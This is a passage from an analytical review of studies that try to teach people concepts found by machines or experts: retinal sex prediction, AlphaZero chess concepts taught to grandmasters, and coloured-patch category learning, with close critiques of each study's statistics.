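When the less noticeable cue, the dark areas, moved to the neighbouring part, the share of students who learned it fell from about three in four to one in five. The curve was no harder to learn in that part. The 29 students who had to learn the dark areas in the hard position had the curve in the easy one, and 11 of them learned neither rule, compared with one of the other 19 students. The groups are unequal because Gabrys set out to have nine students in each condition who had learned at least one rule. The hard rule may have kept some of the 29 from learning the easy one.

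Gabrys suggests that people look for an explanation inside an object before they look outside it, which is sensible with ordinary objects but misleading with spectrograms. A conspicuous cue can overcome this habit, but that doesn't explain why only two of ten students in the first experiment learned to use the curve in the neighbouring vowel, when 17 of 19 did in the second. The main change was that students in the second experiment no longer had to name the vowel. Gabrys thinks that those in the first had assigned the curve to the vowel and so stopped considering it for the consonant. The second experiment did not test this properly, because half the students were told to learn only one side of the picture and several admitted that they had ignored the instruction.

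If Gabrys is right, Liberman and colleagues had identified a real obstacle to finding a rule, but people can still use the rule once they have it. A teacher could have told the students the rule for d and g in one sentence. In *Acoustic-Phonetic Knowledge Representation*, Zue likewise concluded from his reading experiments that phonetic rules can extract a great deal of information from the speech signal.

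Some of the skill is harder to write down. Lamel turned the readers' knowledge into a computer program, which chose the right stop consonant for 88% of 94 examples that people had both heard and read correctly. She found the work much harder than she expected, because readers did more than they could describe, even when she asked them to explain their reasoning. When pieces of evidence conflicted, readers could choose which to follow, but Lamel could not fully reproduce how they chose.

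## Sex from retinal photographs: a machine-found difference partly taught

Chick sexers and Victor Zue could already do the tasks that others wanted to learn, so researchers could watch them work and ask them questions. Telling men from women by photographs of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, was different because only a machine could do this well. In a retinal photograph, blood vessels spread out from a bright round spot, the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. To one side is the macula, the area of sharpest vision, with the fovea at its centre. Eye doctors search such photographs for signs of disease, but they are not trained to identify the patient's sex.

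In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017, journal version 2018), Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients to predict risk factors for heart disease, including sex. The networks predicted sex with an AUC of 0.97 in two groups of new patients, one of 12,026 people and one of 999.

AUC, short for "area under the curve", measures how well scores separate two groups. Suppose the network gives a photograph a higher score the more likely the eye is to be a man's. If we pick one man and one woman at random, the AUC is the probability that the man's photograph has the higher score, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This differs from accuracy, the share of photographs the network labels correctly, although some later papers quote this result as 97% accuracy. If the scores for each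 sex follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.97 means the network can label about 91% of photographs correctly.

The ophthalmologists in Poplin's study described heatmaps and did not judge sex themselves. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues later showed 26 ophthalmologists pairs of photographs, one of a man's eye and one of a woman's, and asked them to pick the man's. They were right 51.6% of the time, no better than guessing. The researchers then tried to find out what a network had learned and teach it to people.

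### From heatmaps to five differences

Poplin's heatmaps mostly highlighted the optic disc. A heatmap can show where a network finds its evidence but not what the evidence is, as if the chick sexer Heimer Carlson had circled the bump and nobody had described its shape. Ilanchezian and colleagues (2021) considered even the location uncertain, because the heatmaps only tentatively indicated the disc, the macula and the vessels.

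Delavari and colleagues trained their own network on 3,306 photographs. They used only healthy eyes, so that the network could not rely on diseases that are more common in one sex. On new photographs, its AUC was 0.728 for those from a Vancouver hospital and 0.658 for those from a public collection. Poplin and colleagues' network reached 0.97, but they had about 540 times as many photographs.

To see what the network responded to, the researchers had a program alter photographs step by step to raise the network's score for "male" or "female". The "male" versions gained thick tubes that looked like blood vessels. Their optic discs also stood out more, while those in the "female" versions faded. The researchers used these pictures and heatmaps to draw up 14 measurable hypotheses, such as that men's vessels cover more of the retina or that men's discs have sharper edges.

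They first tested all 14 on 100 photographs that had played no part in training. Nine showed a significant difference, where chance alone would produce about one. They then tested the nine on 400 more photographs, with a stricter criterion to allow for the number of tests, and five held up. Compared with women's eyes, men's eyes had

- a greater total length of blood vessels,
- more vessel branches,
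- more nodes, the points that link the branches,
- more vessel coverage in the upper quarter on the side of the temple, and
- a darker ring around the optic disc.

The differences were also smaller in the second test. Men and women differed by 1.07 standard deviations in the number of branches in the first test, but by only 0.27 in the second. The difference in disc size fell from 0.71 to 0.12 and was no longer significant. This often happens when researchers select the largest effects in a small sample, since some are large by luck. Two of the five differences that remained significant were barely so, with p-values of 0.045 and 0.048 against a threshold of 0.05. The evidence for these two is weaker still because the 400 photographs came from about 300 people, and two eyes of one person are not independent.

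The people in the network's training photographs were also older than those in the tests. *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery* (Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the work, reports that the hospital patients in the training set were 82 years old on average, while the people in the two tests averaged 43. A difference that appears only in old age could therefore have helped the network and still failed the tests.

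### The fifteen-minute lesson

The 26 ophthalmologists and 31 people with no experience of retinal photographs took the same course. They began with 100 pairs, choosing the man's eye in each, with no time limit and no feedback. They then watched a short presentation that described the differences and illustrated how they might look, and practised on 50 pairs. After each practice choice, the computer highlighted the correct photograph. The presentation and practice together took about 15 minutes. Finally, they judged another block of 100 pairs without feedback.

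| Group | Before the lesson | During practice | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ophthalmologists | 51.6% | 74.3% | 65.9% |
| Non-experts | 52.0% | 80.2% | 66.2% |

Years of looking at retinas gave the ophthalmologists no advantage. Delavari and colleagues compare this with chick sexing and suggest that the hard part is finding the feature rather than applying it.

The study had no untrained control group, since the non-experts had the same lesson as the doctors, so both groups could in principle have improved through practice alone. Practice is unlikely to explain a gain of 14 points, because nobody was told in the first block which eyes were men's, and the uninstructed novices in the chick study did not improve on their second test. But no group received only one of the lesson's two parts. People may have learned mainly from the presentation, or found a difference for themselves in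 the 50 pairs with feedback.

The article also does not state whether the final test used new photographs. Reusing the first 100 pairs would do little harm, because participants never learned the answers, but reusing the 50 practice pairs could inflate the scores. If all 50 were among the final 100, a person who had learned nothing general could have scored 66% by remembering the answers to 32 of them and guessing the rest. Remembering that many after one look at each pair would be very hard, so the gain is probably real, but a report of a transfer test should explicitly rule out this explanation.

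Practice scores were 8 and 14 points higher than final test scores, which is puzzling because feedback came only after each choice and so could not help with that pair. Perhaps the researchers chose clearer examples for practice or repeated some pairs. If the practice pairs were clearer, people could apply the rules fairly well when the differences were easy to see, and the final score depended partly on how many such pairs the test contained.

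### Why people stopped at 66%

People chose the man's eye from a pair, which is the task that defines the AUC, so their scores are on the same scale as the networks'. The two groups scored 66%, which matches the team's own network on the public photographs (0.658) but is below the same network on the hospital photographs (0.728) and far below Poplin's network (0.97). Their gain over guessing was about 70% of the gain needed to reach 0.728, but only a third of that needed to reach 0.97. These comparisons are rough because the photographs differed.

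Delavari and colleagues describe people as "on par" with the network and suggest that they learned everything that was extracted from it. In Vancouver Coastal Health Research Institute's *Novel AI model explains retinal sex difference* (2024), Ipek Oruç, who led the research, attributes the remaining shortfall from 100% to differences that nobody has discovered yet. Both statements can be true. A network trained on 3,306 photographs may have missed much of what Poplin's network found, and lessons drawn from the smaller network could not then teach it. The shortfall may also have other causes.

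The taught features may contain too little information. The largest of the five differences, 0.3 standard deviations, would give the right answer for about 58% of pairs if a person used only that feature and measured it perfectly. If the features are independent, their combined difference is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For all five this is 0.55 standard deviations, or about 65% of pairs. The true figure is probably lower, because the length of the vessels and the numbers of branches and nodes largely measure the same thing. Including only the best of those three gives about 62%. People therefore did at least as well as the measured differences should allow. They may have noticed something extra during practice, or they may have judged these features more accurately by eye than the software measured them.

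People may also have applied the rules badly, but there is little sign that some applied them much better than others. After the lesson, the standard deviation of individual scores was 4.0 points among the ophthalmologists and 3.7 among the others. Luck alone would produce about 4.7 in a group of equally skilled people who each judged 100 pairs. A separate test of how well people recognise unfamiliar objects also did not predict who improved most, which is to be expected if everyone improved by about the same amount. Scores varied far more in the curve-sorting experiment by Baer and colleagues.

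This is evidence against large differences between learners, but not against a weakness they all share. Everybody may find it equally hard to judge whether one ring is 2% darker than another. Researchers could check this by having a computer apply the five measurements to the same 100 pairs. If the computer scored 66%, people had used the features about as well as possible, but if it scored 80%, they had missed much of the information in them.

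Finally, the networks may use something that was not in the lesson, and the most obvious candidate is the macula. Ilanchezian and colleagues built a network whose decisions can be traced to small patches of the picture, and Delavari and colleagues report that its evidence for "female" came mostly from the macula. Korot and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, found that their network was 85.4% accurate on healthy eyes but 69.4% when disease had damaged the fovea. Delavari and colleagues tested two hypotheses about this area, vessel coverage and the size of the zone without vessels, but found support for neither. They acknowledge that their pictures did not lead them to look for other differences in the macula.

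### Features measured by eye doctors

Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues (2020) started from features eye doctors already knew about instead of from a network. For *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, they photographed the right eyes of 76 men and 36 women and measured features such as the colour around the optic disc, the disc's shape and the angles of the vessels. They combined seven of these measurements in a formula and predicted each person's sex after fitting the formula to the other 111 people. The AUC was 0.779.

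The men's retinas looked redder, probably because a thinner layer of tissue lets the large vessels behind the retina show through. The arteries on the temple side ran closer to the macula in the women's eyes. None of the 14 hypotheses from the Vancouver network concerned colour or the angles of vessels, so the lesson left out features people can describe that seem to carry information about sex.

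Yamashita and colleagues did not teach anyone to judge sex by eye, despite their paper's title. An expert took the measurements with software, which needed about 10 minutes per photograph, and the formula then predicted sex from them. They found no single prominent feature and thought this explained why people do not notice the difference. Their volunteers were young Japanese adults, most of them short-sighted, so the formula may not suit other people. Delavari and colleagues object that the study tested about 40 measurements on the same data without allowing for the number of tests, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

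It is also unclear whether any network uses these features. Yamashita and colleagues wrote that they had not tried to trace how the AI reached its answers. They wanted to know whether sex could also be identified from familiar measurements, and they thought that unknown ones might explain why their result fell short of 0.97. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking*, a later study of residents of the Japanese island of Kumejima, still calls the features behind the network's predictions elusive.

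### An earlier lesson that almost failed

Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020) replied to Yamashita and colleagues in a letter under the same title. They agreed that vessel angles differ between the sexes but found no difference in colour. They suspected that they had removed it by evening out the colours in their photographs to increase contrast. Their network labelled 82.9% of single photographs correctly.

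The letter also describes a teaching experiment done three years before the one in Vancouver. An online tutorial taught visible features, such as the angle between two veins on the nose side of the disc. Users then practised on 50 photographs with feedback and took a test of 50 more without it. The 210 participants averaged 54%, which was significantly but only slightly better than guessing. The best scored about 70%, but the luckiest of 210 people guessing on 50 photographs would typically score about 70% too, so this isn't good evidence that a few people had learned the skill.

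Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network used further features that "remain unknown or even unconceivable to us". Three years later, people who had learned about other features scored 66%, although a reader in 2020 could have taken the quiz as a sign that people could not see the difference. The later task was easier because people compared two photographs instead of judging one. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, 54% on single photographs corresponds to about 56% on pairs, so a gap of about 10 points remains. The photographs and participants also differed, but the choice of features plausibly explains much of the gap.

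### A model's concept and a hypothesis about it

In both experiments, people learned descriptions that researchers had written after studying a network. Such a description may not match the network's concept, for several reasons. The altered photographs may show only part of what the network responds to. The researchers may misread the photographs, and Delavari and colleagues call interpreting them inherently subjective. A described feature may also differ between men and women without affecting the network's answers.

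In the earlier version of the Vancouver study, Delavari and colleagues overlook the last possibility. They state that the network uses the five differences, because the hypotheses came only from the network. But their tests compared men's eyes with women's, so the results show only that the differences exist. To test whether the network uses them, researchers would have to change only one feature in a photograph, such as the darkness of the ring. If the network's score does not move, it does not use that feature, at least in that photograph.

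Dieck and colleagues tested one hypothesis about how their network identified sex. Most women have two X chromosomes, and each cell switches one off at random, which might leave a patchy pattern in the retina. People with Turner syndrome have a single X chromosome and would lack this pattern, so a network that relied on it should have trouble with their photographs. The network labelled 33 of 36 such photographs as female, so the researchers dropped the idea. They also covered small parts of photographs with grey squares and recorded how the score changed. In about 80% of 120 photographs, covering the area around the optic disc strongly affected the score.

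Scoring a lesson raises the same problem. A test of a machine concept should compare people's answers with the network's, but the Vancouver team compared them with the patients' actual sex. On the hospital photographs, someone who copied the network perfectly would score 73%, and someone who scored 66% might be using entirely different evidence from the network. If people are right about 66% of pairs and the network about 73%, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will give the same answer for about 57% of pairs. If their mistakes overlap as much as possible, they will agree on 93%. We can't tell from the two scores which is the case. Comparing answers pair by pair, as Biederman and Shiffrar did with novices and chick sexers, would help to settle it. Dieck and colleagues found no significant correlation between people's confidence and their network's on individual photographs, but answers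 barely better than guessing would be unlikely to produce one.

The distinction matters less for interpreting the success in Vancouver. Unless the test repeated practice pairs, people learned something real about men's and women's eyes, whatever the network uses. The distinction would have mattered a great deal if the score had stayed at 50% after the lesson. The features might have been too weak to help, the slides might have described them badly, or fifteen minutes might have been too short. The failure would have been little evidence about whether people can learn the network's own concept, because nobody had tried to teach it except through the five descriptions.

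The teaching power of such a lesson is the product of several probabilities. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the descriptions capture enough of the difference to show up in a test. If they do, there is an 80% chance that learners will understand them from the slides, and learners who understand them have an 80% chance of applying them well enough after 15 minutes. The teaching power is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.32, so a failure would raise the probability that the difference is unlearnable from 30% to only about 39%. Better slides and more practice could raise the teaching power to at most 0.5, because the hypotheses chosen for the descriptions would still have a 50% chance of capturing too little of the difference.

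## AlphaZero's chess concepts: filtered for teachability before people saw them

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted concepts from the internal activity of AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. They then tried to teach these concepts to four of the world's best players. The Vancouver researchers taught people their own descriptions of what a network might have learned, but Schut and colleagues used only example positions and AlphaZero's moves. They checked whether another neural network could learn from the examples before showing any to the players.

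### Finding a concept that nobody has named

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes in a chess position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the result. The search uses both to explore possible continuations and choose a move. Each layer of the network represents the position as a list of numbers, called activations. The researchers took concepts from two layers, one of which, layer 19, has 16,384 activations.

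Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction, v, a list of weights with one for each of the network's activations, z. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score, v · z, for how strongly the concept is present in a position. The network determines this score for every position, so the direction defines a machine concept.

The researchers wanted concepts that explain plans. For a given position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search rated best and another that it rated lower. If the best plan works by increasing something, such as the activity of White's pieces, the score should be at least as high along the best continuation as along the weaker one:

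v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the better and the weaker continuation. For plans that work by preventing something, the researchers reversed the inequality. They skipped pairs of continuations that AlphaZero rated about equally, because the choice between them might be arbitrary.

Many directions satisfy these conditions. The researchers chose the one with the smallest sum of absolute weights, which tends to set most weights to zero. This is a convex optimisation problem, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on one that only beats its neighbours. (In practice the conditions need a small margin, since a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy them all.)

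Suppose a network had only three activations, and the better continuation differed from the weaker one by (0, 2, −3). With a required margin of 1, the solution with the smallest total absolute weight puts −1/3 on the third activation and zero on the others. If a second comparison has a difference of (1, 2, 0), the third activation can't separate that pair, and the smallest solution for both comparisons puts 1/2 on the second activation alone. A single comparison can therefore pick out an accidental direction. Schut and colleagues reduced this risk by comparing the best continuation with several weaker ones that branched off at different moves.

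To find ideas that AlphaZero had learned late, researchers used positions from its games in which two versions of the program preferred different moves. The stronger version's Elo chess rating was 75 points higher, so it would score about 61% of the points against the other.

### The machine student and the two filters

Some directions found this way describe ideas people already know, and others fit only one position. For each direction, the researchers searched for more positions in which AlphaZero's best continuation satisfied the same inequalities. They called these positions prototypes and split them at random into a teaching set and a test set.

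The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero, saved during its training. For each concept, the researchers picked the latest version that chose the same move as the finished program in fewer than 20% of the test positions. This version could play chess but apparently had not learned the concept. The researchers trained it to match AlphaZero's probabilities for all the moves in the teaching positions, then counted how often it chose the same move as AlphaZero in the test positions.

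A weak player might improve after any lesson from a strong one, so the researchers also trained students on random positions from AlphaZero's games. These students improved much less on the concept positions than those trained on prototypes. In the examples the article reports, 50 passes through a small set of prototypes raised the student to a level that would have taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations of self-play. The students also got better at random positions, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill.

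This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts. Schut and colleagues attribute the cut to the 20% rule for choosing a student, so the figure is not the share of concepts that the student could not learn. They do not report how many concepts a student tried and failed to learn.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept from the first k main directions in which activations vary across grandmasters' games, then did the same with AlphaZero's games. They kept a concept only if the error was larger with the grandmasters' directions for every k they tried. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 24 of every 1,000 concepts passed the first filter, and 17 or 18 passed both.

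A positive score means that a concept fits AlphaZero's games better than human games. People may still have thought of the concept, because players can know an idea and rarely use it. Schut and colleagues accept that a concept may be closely related to familiar ones, such as sacrificing a piece for a long-term advantage, and still be new in the kind of position where it applies.

### Four grandmasters

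All four players held or had held world championship titles. Each received a different set of three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. They first chose moves without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and finally solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept.

An answer was correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. The totals and the changes in percentage points below come from the published scores.

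| Grandmaster | Before the solutions | After the solutions | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

(The article prints a gain of 6% for the fourth player, which would be right for 7 of 16.)

One player improved from zero to two correct out of four puzzles on a concept that the article describes in detail. In one of these puzzles, the player moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved the bishop to g5, which tempts Black to chase it away by pushing a pawn to h6, and then retreated to e3. The bishop ends up on the same square, but Black's king is weaker because the pawn has advanced. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, which leaves White better if the pawn is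 on h6 but lost if it is still on h7.

In another puzzle for the same concept, a quiet queen move prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit that the similarity between the two puzzles is not obvious. They mapped the concept's links to ideas that people have labelled, including gaining space and recapturing pieces, but could not define it. So nobody could ask the players to state the concept, as Baer and colleagues asked people to name the pattern in a curve. The players' moves are the only measure of whether they grasped it.

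### Other explanations for the gains

If the solutions had no effect, randomly splitting the same right and wrong answers between the two tests would produce a gain this large about 2% of the time. This calculation also covers the chance that the easier puzzles fell in the second test, because the researchers assigned puzzles to the tests at random. But the result depends heavily on the first grandmaster, who began with no correct answers. Without him, the other three rose from 33% to 49%, and a gain that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

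Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error makes the result look firmer than the counts support. Players improved on eight concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. If each change was a whole number of puzzles, the standard error must be at least about 0.3 to fit those counts and that average. The gain would still be statistically significant with a standard error of 0.3, but only moderately so.

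Chance is therefore an unlikely but not negligible explanation for the improvement. Practice and expectation are harder to dismiss, because the article describes no group that solved both sets of puzzles without seeing the solutions. After seeing a dozen of AlphaZero's answers, a player could conclude that the natural move is usually wrong and start looking for a strange one. That would raise the score on the second test even if the player had learned none of the concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level routinely look for unusual ideas and so need less prompting.

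The researchers controlled for a similar problem with the machine student by training it on random positions. They could have run a similar control with people by showing a player solutions to random positions from AlphaZero's games, or by leaving one concept's solutions out of the lesson. If the player improved as much on that concept as on the others, the gain would have come from practice or a general change of approach.

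How much this matters depends on the false-positive rate. In the earlier example, where that rate was 5%, one success after weak teaching lowered the probability of unlearnability from 30% to 5%. If practice and expectation raise the rate to 20%, the same success lowers the probability only to 18%.

*Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on the chess site Lichess, suggests that grandmasters often know an idea and see it in the position but miss a critical move several steps later. In the bishop puzzle, for example, the difference between the two moves appears only in a long variation with a queen sacrifice. A missed move may therefore reflect weaker calculation rather than a missing concept.

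This objection explains the low scores better than it explains the gains, since a few dozen puzzles would hardly improve a grandmaster's ability to calculate. But it means that a player who fully understood a concept might still miss many of the puzzles, so the final score of 47% could be close to what a person who knows the concepts can achieve, or far below it.

Schut and colleagues also note that the puzzles differed in difficulty, that some players may have overthought their answers, and that the time was fixed. They add that players could not try their own moves against AlphaZero to see why it had rejected them. In the abstract, they call the human study "preliminary" and present it as a proof of concept.

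### What the machine student can diagnose

If the grandmasters had failed, the student's success would have helped to explain why. When a student learns a concept from a set of positions and applies it to new ones, this shows that the positions contain enough information for at least one learner. If people fail with the same positions, the cause is more likely to be how they learn, how long they practised or what they saw. If the student also fails, the examples may be the problem.

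The check improves one factor in the teaching power. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the examples carry the concept, and a 60% chance that people learn a learnable concept from examples that carry it. The teaching power is then 0.3, and a failure raises the probability that the concept is unlearnable from 30% to about 38%. If the student's success makes it 90% likely that the examples carry the concept, the teaching power rises to 0.54, and the same failure raises the probability from 30% to 48%. Even perfect examples would raise it to only 52%, because people could still fail for other reasons.

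The student also had more to learn from than the players. It received AlphaZero's probabilities for all the moves in each position, which indicate how good the alternatives are, while the players saw AlphaZero's continuations. The student went through its examples 50 times, while each player had a fixed amount of time to learn from 12 or 16 solved puzzles. A closer check would train the student on the moves alone, with four positions per concept. If the student then failed, the players' lesson might have contained too little information for anyone to learn the concept.

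The larger difficulty is that the student is an early version of the teacher. It has the same architecture and receives the same inputs, and its layers already represent chess positions in a partly similar way. If a concept depends on a weighted sum of several thousand activations, the student may already compute most of them and only have to adjust how it combines them, whereas a person has to work out the sum from the pieces on the board. The student's success would then be very weak evidence that people could learn the concept.

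In chess, people can see the same position that the network receives. With photographs, a student network may also use differences between pixels that are too small for people to see, so its success is an even poorer guide to what people can learn. For chess, a network with a different design, trained only on human games, would be a stricter check because it would share less with AlphaZero.

A failing student doesn't prove that the examples are bad either. The researchers chose students that usually disagreed with AlphaZero, and some may have been too weak to follow the plans. A grandmaster knows a lot about chess that such a student doesn't, and might learn from examples that didn't help the student. So the filter could have removed concepts that people would have learned.

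### How many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn

Schut and colleagues conclude that most of the 13 concepts they tested were learnable, because players improved on eight of them. Each test had only four puzzles, which is too few to support that conclusion. If nobody had learned anything and every puzzle were equally hard, about four or five of the 13 concepts would show an improvement by luck, and as many would show a decline. The declines on two concepts are equally weak evidence that those concepts are unlearnable.

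Even a reliable figure for the 13 would not apply to AlphaZero's concepts in general, because the researchers taught only concepts that had passed both filters. If eight in 13 of those concepts are learnable, they make up about 1% of the directions first found. Nobody taught people the discarded directions, so the learnable share of all the directions could be anywhere from about 1% to about 99%. Some of the discarded directions describe ideas that chess players already know, so people can learn them, while others may not be concepts at all.

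The collection was also incomplete. Schut and colleagues looked for sparse linear directions, but AlphaZero may represent other concepts in more complicated ways. They also looked for a single concept behind each plan, although a plan can serve several purposes at once. The filters suited the goal of finding something new that a person could learn. Estimating the share of concepts that are learnable would require teaching people a random sample, including ones the student had failed to learn.

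### Later work on chess and Go

Nobody seems to have repeated the teaching experiment with other players. Schut and colleagues could not share AlphaZero's code and games, which are proprietary, or the players' individual answers. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) offers a way to work without AlphaZero's code and games by extending the search for concepts behind plans to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero.

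A repeat could also use a harder transfer test, such as positions from Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) notes that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess positions. The network in the 2025 paper has a rating of 2750 in standard chess but plays closer to amateur level in Chess960. If AlphaZero's concepts were similarly tied to familiar layouts, its moves in shuffled positions might no longer be a good standard for grading people's answers.

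Press and Golubev (2026) studied explanations in words in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. They gave language models four positions in which a player had kept an advantage and four in which the player had chosen a weaker move, and asked for a rule, written as a short program, that separated the two groups. One proposed rule, "Black has a pawn on d6", fitted the examples but also held in a very similar position where a later mistake had lost the advantage.

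To catch such accidents, Press and Golubev tested each rule on 24 new positions, including eight of these near misses, and scored it by its lowest accuracy in any of the three groups. When they asked eight models for rules directly, the average scores ranged from 3% to 17%. When the models built a collection of rules tested on 200,000 positions and then chose from it, the averages ranged from 17% to 30%. The grandmasters faced a similar problem, since many wrong ideas fit four solved puzzles.

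Fifteen titled players then compared explanations from the two methods. They preferred the one from the tested collection in 60% of 232 choices, with a 95% interval from 48.5% to 70.9%. The players were not asked to solve new positions after studying the explanations, so the study measured their preferences rather than how well the explanations taught them.

In Go, the evidence comes mostly from game records. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Shin and colleagues that found human play improved after programs surpassed people. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depended on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. This dependence peaked between 2016 and 2019, after the program AlphaGo had beaten a top professional, and then stayed above its earlier level.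 But the rise began around 2008, when much weaker Go programs were improving. The players chose what to study, and nobody tested them on any particular concept.

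## Coloured-patch categories: failure after the feature is pointed out

Nobody could have told the grandmasters what to look for, because nobody could put the concepts they had to learn into words. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) instead invented categories that a short sentence can describe, such as "pictures with a red segment". People failed to learn some of these categories even after being told which kind of feature mattered.

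People recognise objects mainly by shape, and image-recognition networks can acquire the same preference through training. The three psychologists, from the University of Bristol, wanted to know whether the preference has the same source in both. They did not set out to study teaching, but they tested several explanations for people's failures, one experiment at a time.

### Pictures with two clues

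Each picture showed a figure made of 30 to 55 coloured patches on a white background. The patches formed five straight segments, one long and four short. There were five categories, so the chance level was 20%. Each category had its own arrangement of segments, which the researchers call its shape, and a second feature that depended on the experiment:

- in Experiment 1, a patch of a particular colour at a particular location,
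- in Experiment 2, the colour of one segment,
- in Experiment 3, the average size of the patches, and
- in Experiment 4, the colour of the whole figure.

The figure's position and orientation varied at random, and the location in Experiment 1 stayed the same even when the researchers scattered the segments. The location must therefore have been a place in the frame rather than a part of the figure.

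Online volunteers saw each practice picture for one second, guessed its category and were then told the right answer. After every 60 practice trials they took a transfer test, without feedback, on four kinds of new picture. "Both" pictures had the shape and the second feature of the same category, as in the practice pictures. "Conflict" pictures had the shape of one category and the second feature of another. "Shape" pictures had only the shape, and "non-shape" pictures had only the second feature, with the segments scattered. An answer counted as correct if it matched the shape's category or, for non-shape pictures, the second feature's category. A learner's scores across the four kinds show which features that person was using.

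| Learner relies on | Both | Conflict | Shape | Non-shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| Second feature | high | low | low | high |
| Shape and second feature | high | medium | high | high |
| Neither | low | low | low | low |

### People followed shape and networks did not

The researchers ran two versions of each experiment, with 25 people in each. When both features always predicted the category, people averaged between 70% and 89% on the "both" pictures. On the non-shape pictures in Experiments 1 to 3, they averaged between 20% and 24%, no better than guessing. They had learned the shapes but apparently nothing about the patches, segments or sizes.

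In the other version, a fifth of the practice pictures had no shape, while the second feature was always present. People still followed shape, and in Experiments 1 to 3 their scores on the non-shape pictures stayed between 18% and 24%.

This result is weak evidence that people could not learn the better feature. Someone who used only the shape would get about 84% of the practice pictures right, including all of those with a shape and, by guessing, a fifth of the rest. That person would have little reason to look for another feature, and the researchers found nobody who switched features during practice.

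People did use the colour of the whole figure. In Experiment 4, 13 of 25 relied on it when colour and shape were equally good clues, and 18 of 25 did when colour was the better clue. Hardly anyone learned both.

The image-recognition networks relied more on the second feature in all four experiments, and almost exclusively on it when it was the better clue. Malhotra and colleagues also tested a network that had earlier been trained in a way that encourages it to rely on shape. Even when they let only the last of its 50 layers change, it relied more on the second feature as soon as that feature predicted the category better.

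However, the networks had far more practice than the people. They trained repeatedly on 2,000 pictures until they stopped improving, while each person had 300 practice trials. In the cartoon-bug study, Rubruck and colleagues made the comparison fairer by training one network for each participant on that person's exact sequence of trials.

### Enough information for a perfect memory

To check that people's practice trials contained enough information, Malhotra and colleagues used an ideal observer, a mathematical model that makes the best possible decisions from the information it receives. Their model had no preference for any feature. It counted how often each value of each feature had appeared in each category, then used these counts to work out the most probable category of a new picture.

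If a feature has taken the value k in N_k of the N pictures of a category seen so far, and the feature has V possible values, the model's estimate is

P(value k | category) = (N_k + 1) / (N + V).

The added 1 keeps the model from treating a value as impossible just because it has not appeared yet.

Suppose a red segment marks category 1 and a blue one marks category 2, and the model has seen 20 pictures of each of the five categories. A picture can have from zero to five red segments, so V = 6. The model's probability of exactly one red segment is 21/26 in category 1 and 1/26 in each of the others. A new picture with one red segment therefore favours category 1 over category 2 by 21 to 1. The absence of a blue segment favours category 1 by another 21 to 1, for combined odds of 441 to 1. Category 1 is favoured by the same odds over each of the other three categories, so its probability is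 441/445, or about 99%, if we ignore chance differences in the remaining colours.

So 100 trials can be enough for the model, and people had at least 300. But the model retains every trial. It also receives each picture as a list of features, such as the number of segments in each colour, and does not have to test whether the slant of a segment or the number of patches matters. The examples were therefore sufficient for a learner with a perfect memory and a suitable hypothesis space, but a learner who forgets most of what happened ten trials ago may need many more.

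Difficulty seeing the features probably doesn't explain the failure. The researchers used a palette of 20 colours chosen to be easy to tell apart, and the pictures filled 90% of the screen's height. In a pilot study, people looked at one highlighted patch, saw a blank screen and then clicked on the patch in the same position in a second picture. The median click was a quarter of a patch's width from the target's centre.

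In the pilot, people who knew which patch to watch could see it and remember where it was. In the main task, nobody told people which of the dozens of patches to watch. People may also take in something without noticing it. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* found that people who denied having seen an unexpected object could still, as a group, do better than chance when they had to choose its colour or location. The patch experiments tested only whether people could name categories, so they can't show whether anyone registered the key colours without connecting them to the answers.

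### Taking the shape away

In Experiment 5, the researchers scattered the segments in every picture so that only one clue was useful, and gave each of the four clues to a different group of ten people. They also raised the number of practice trials from 300 to 500.

| Clue | What a learner must take in from each picture | Average test score |
|---|---|---|
| Colour of the whole figure | one colour | 98.67% |
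| Average patch size | one size | 52.40% |
| Colour of one segment | five colours | 21.47% |
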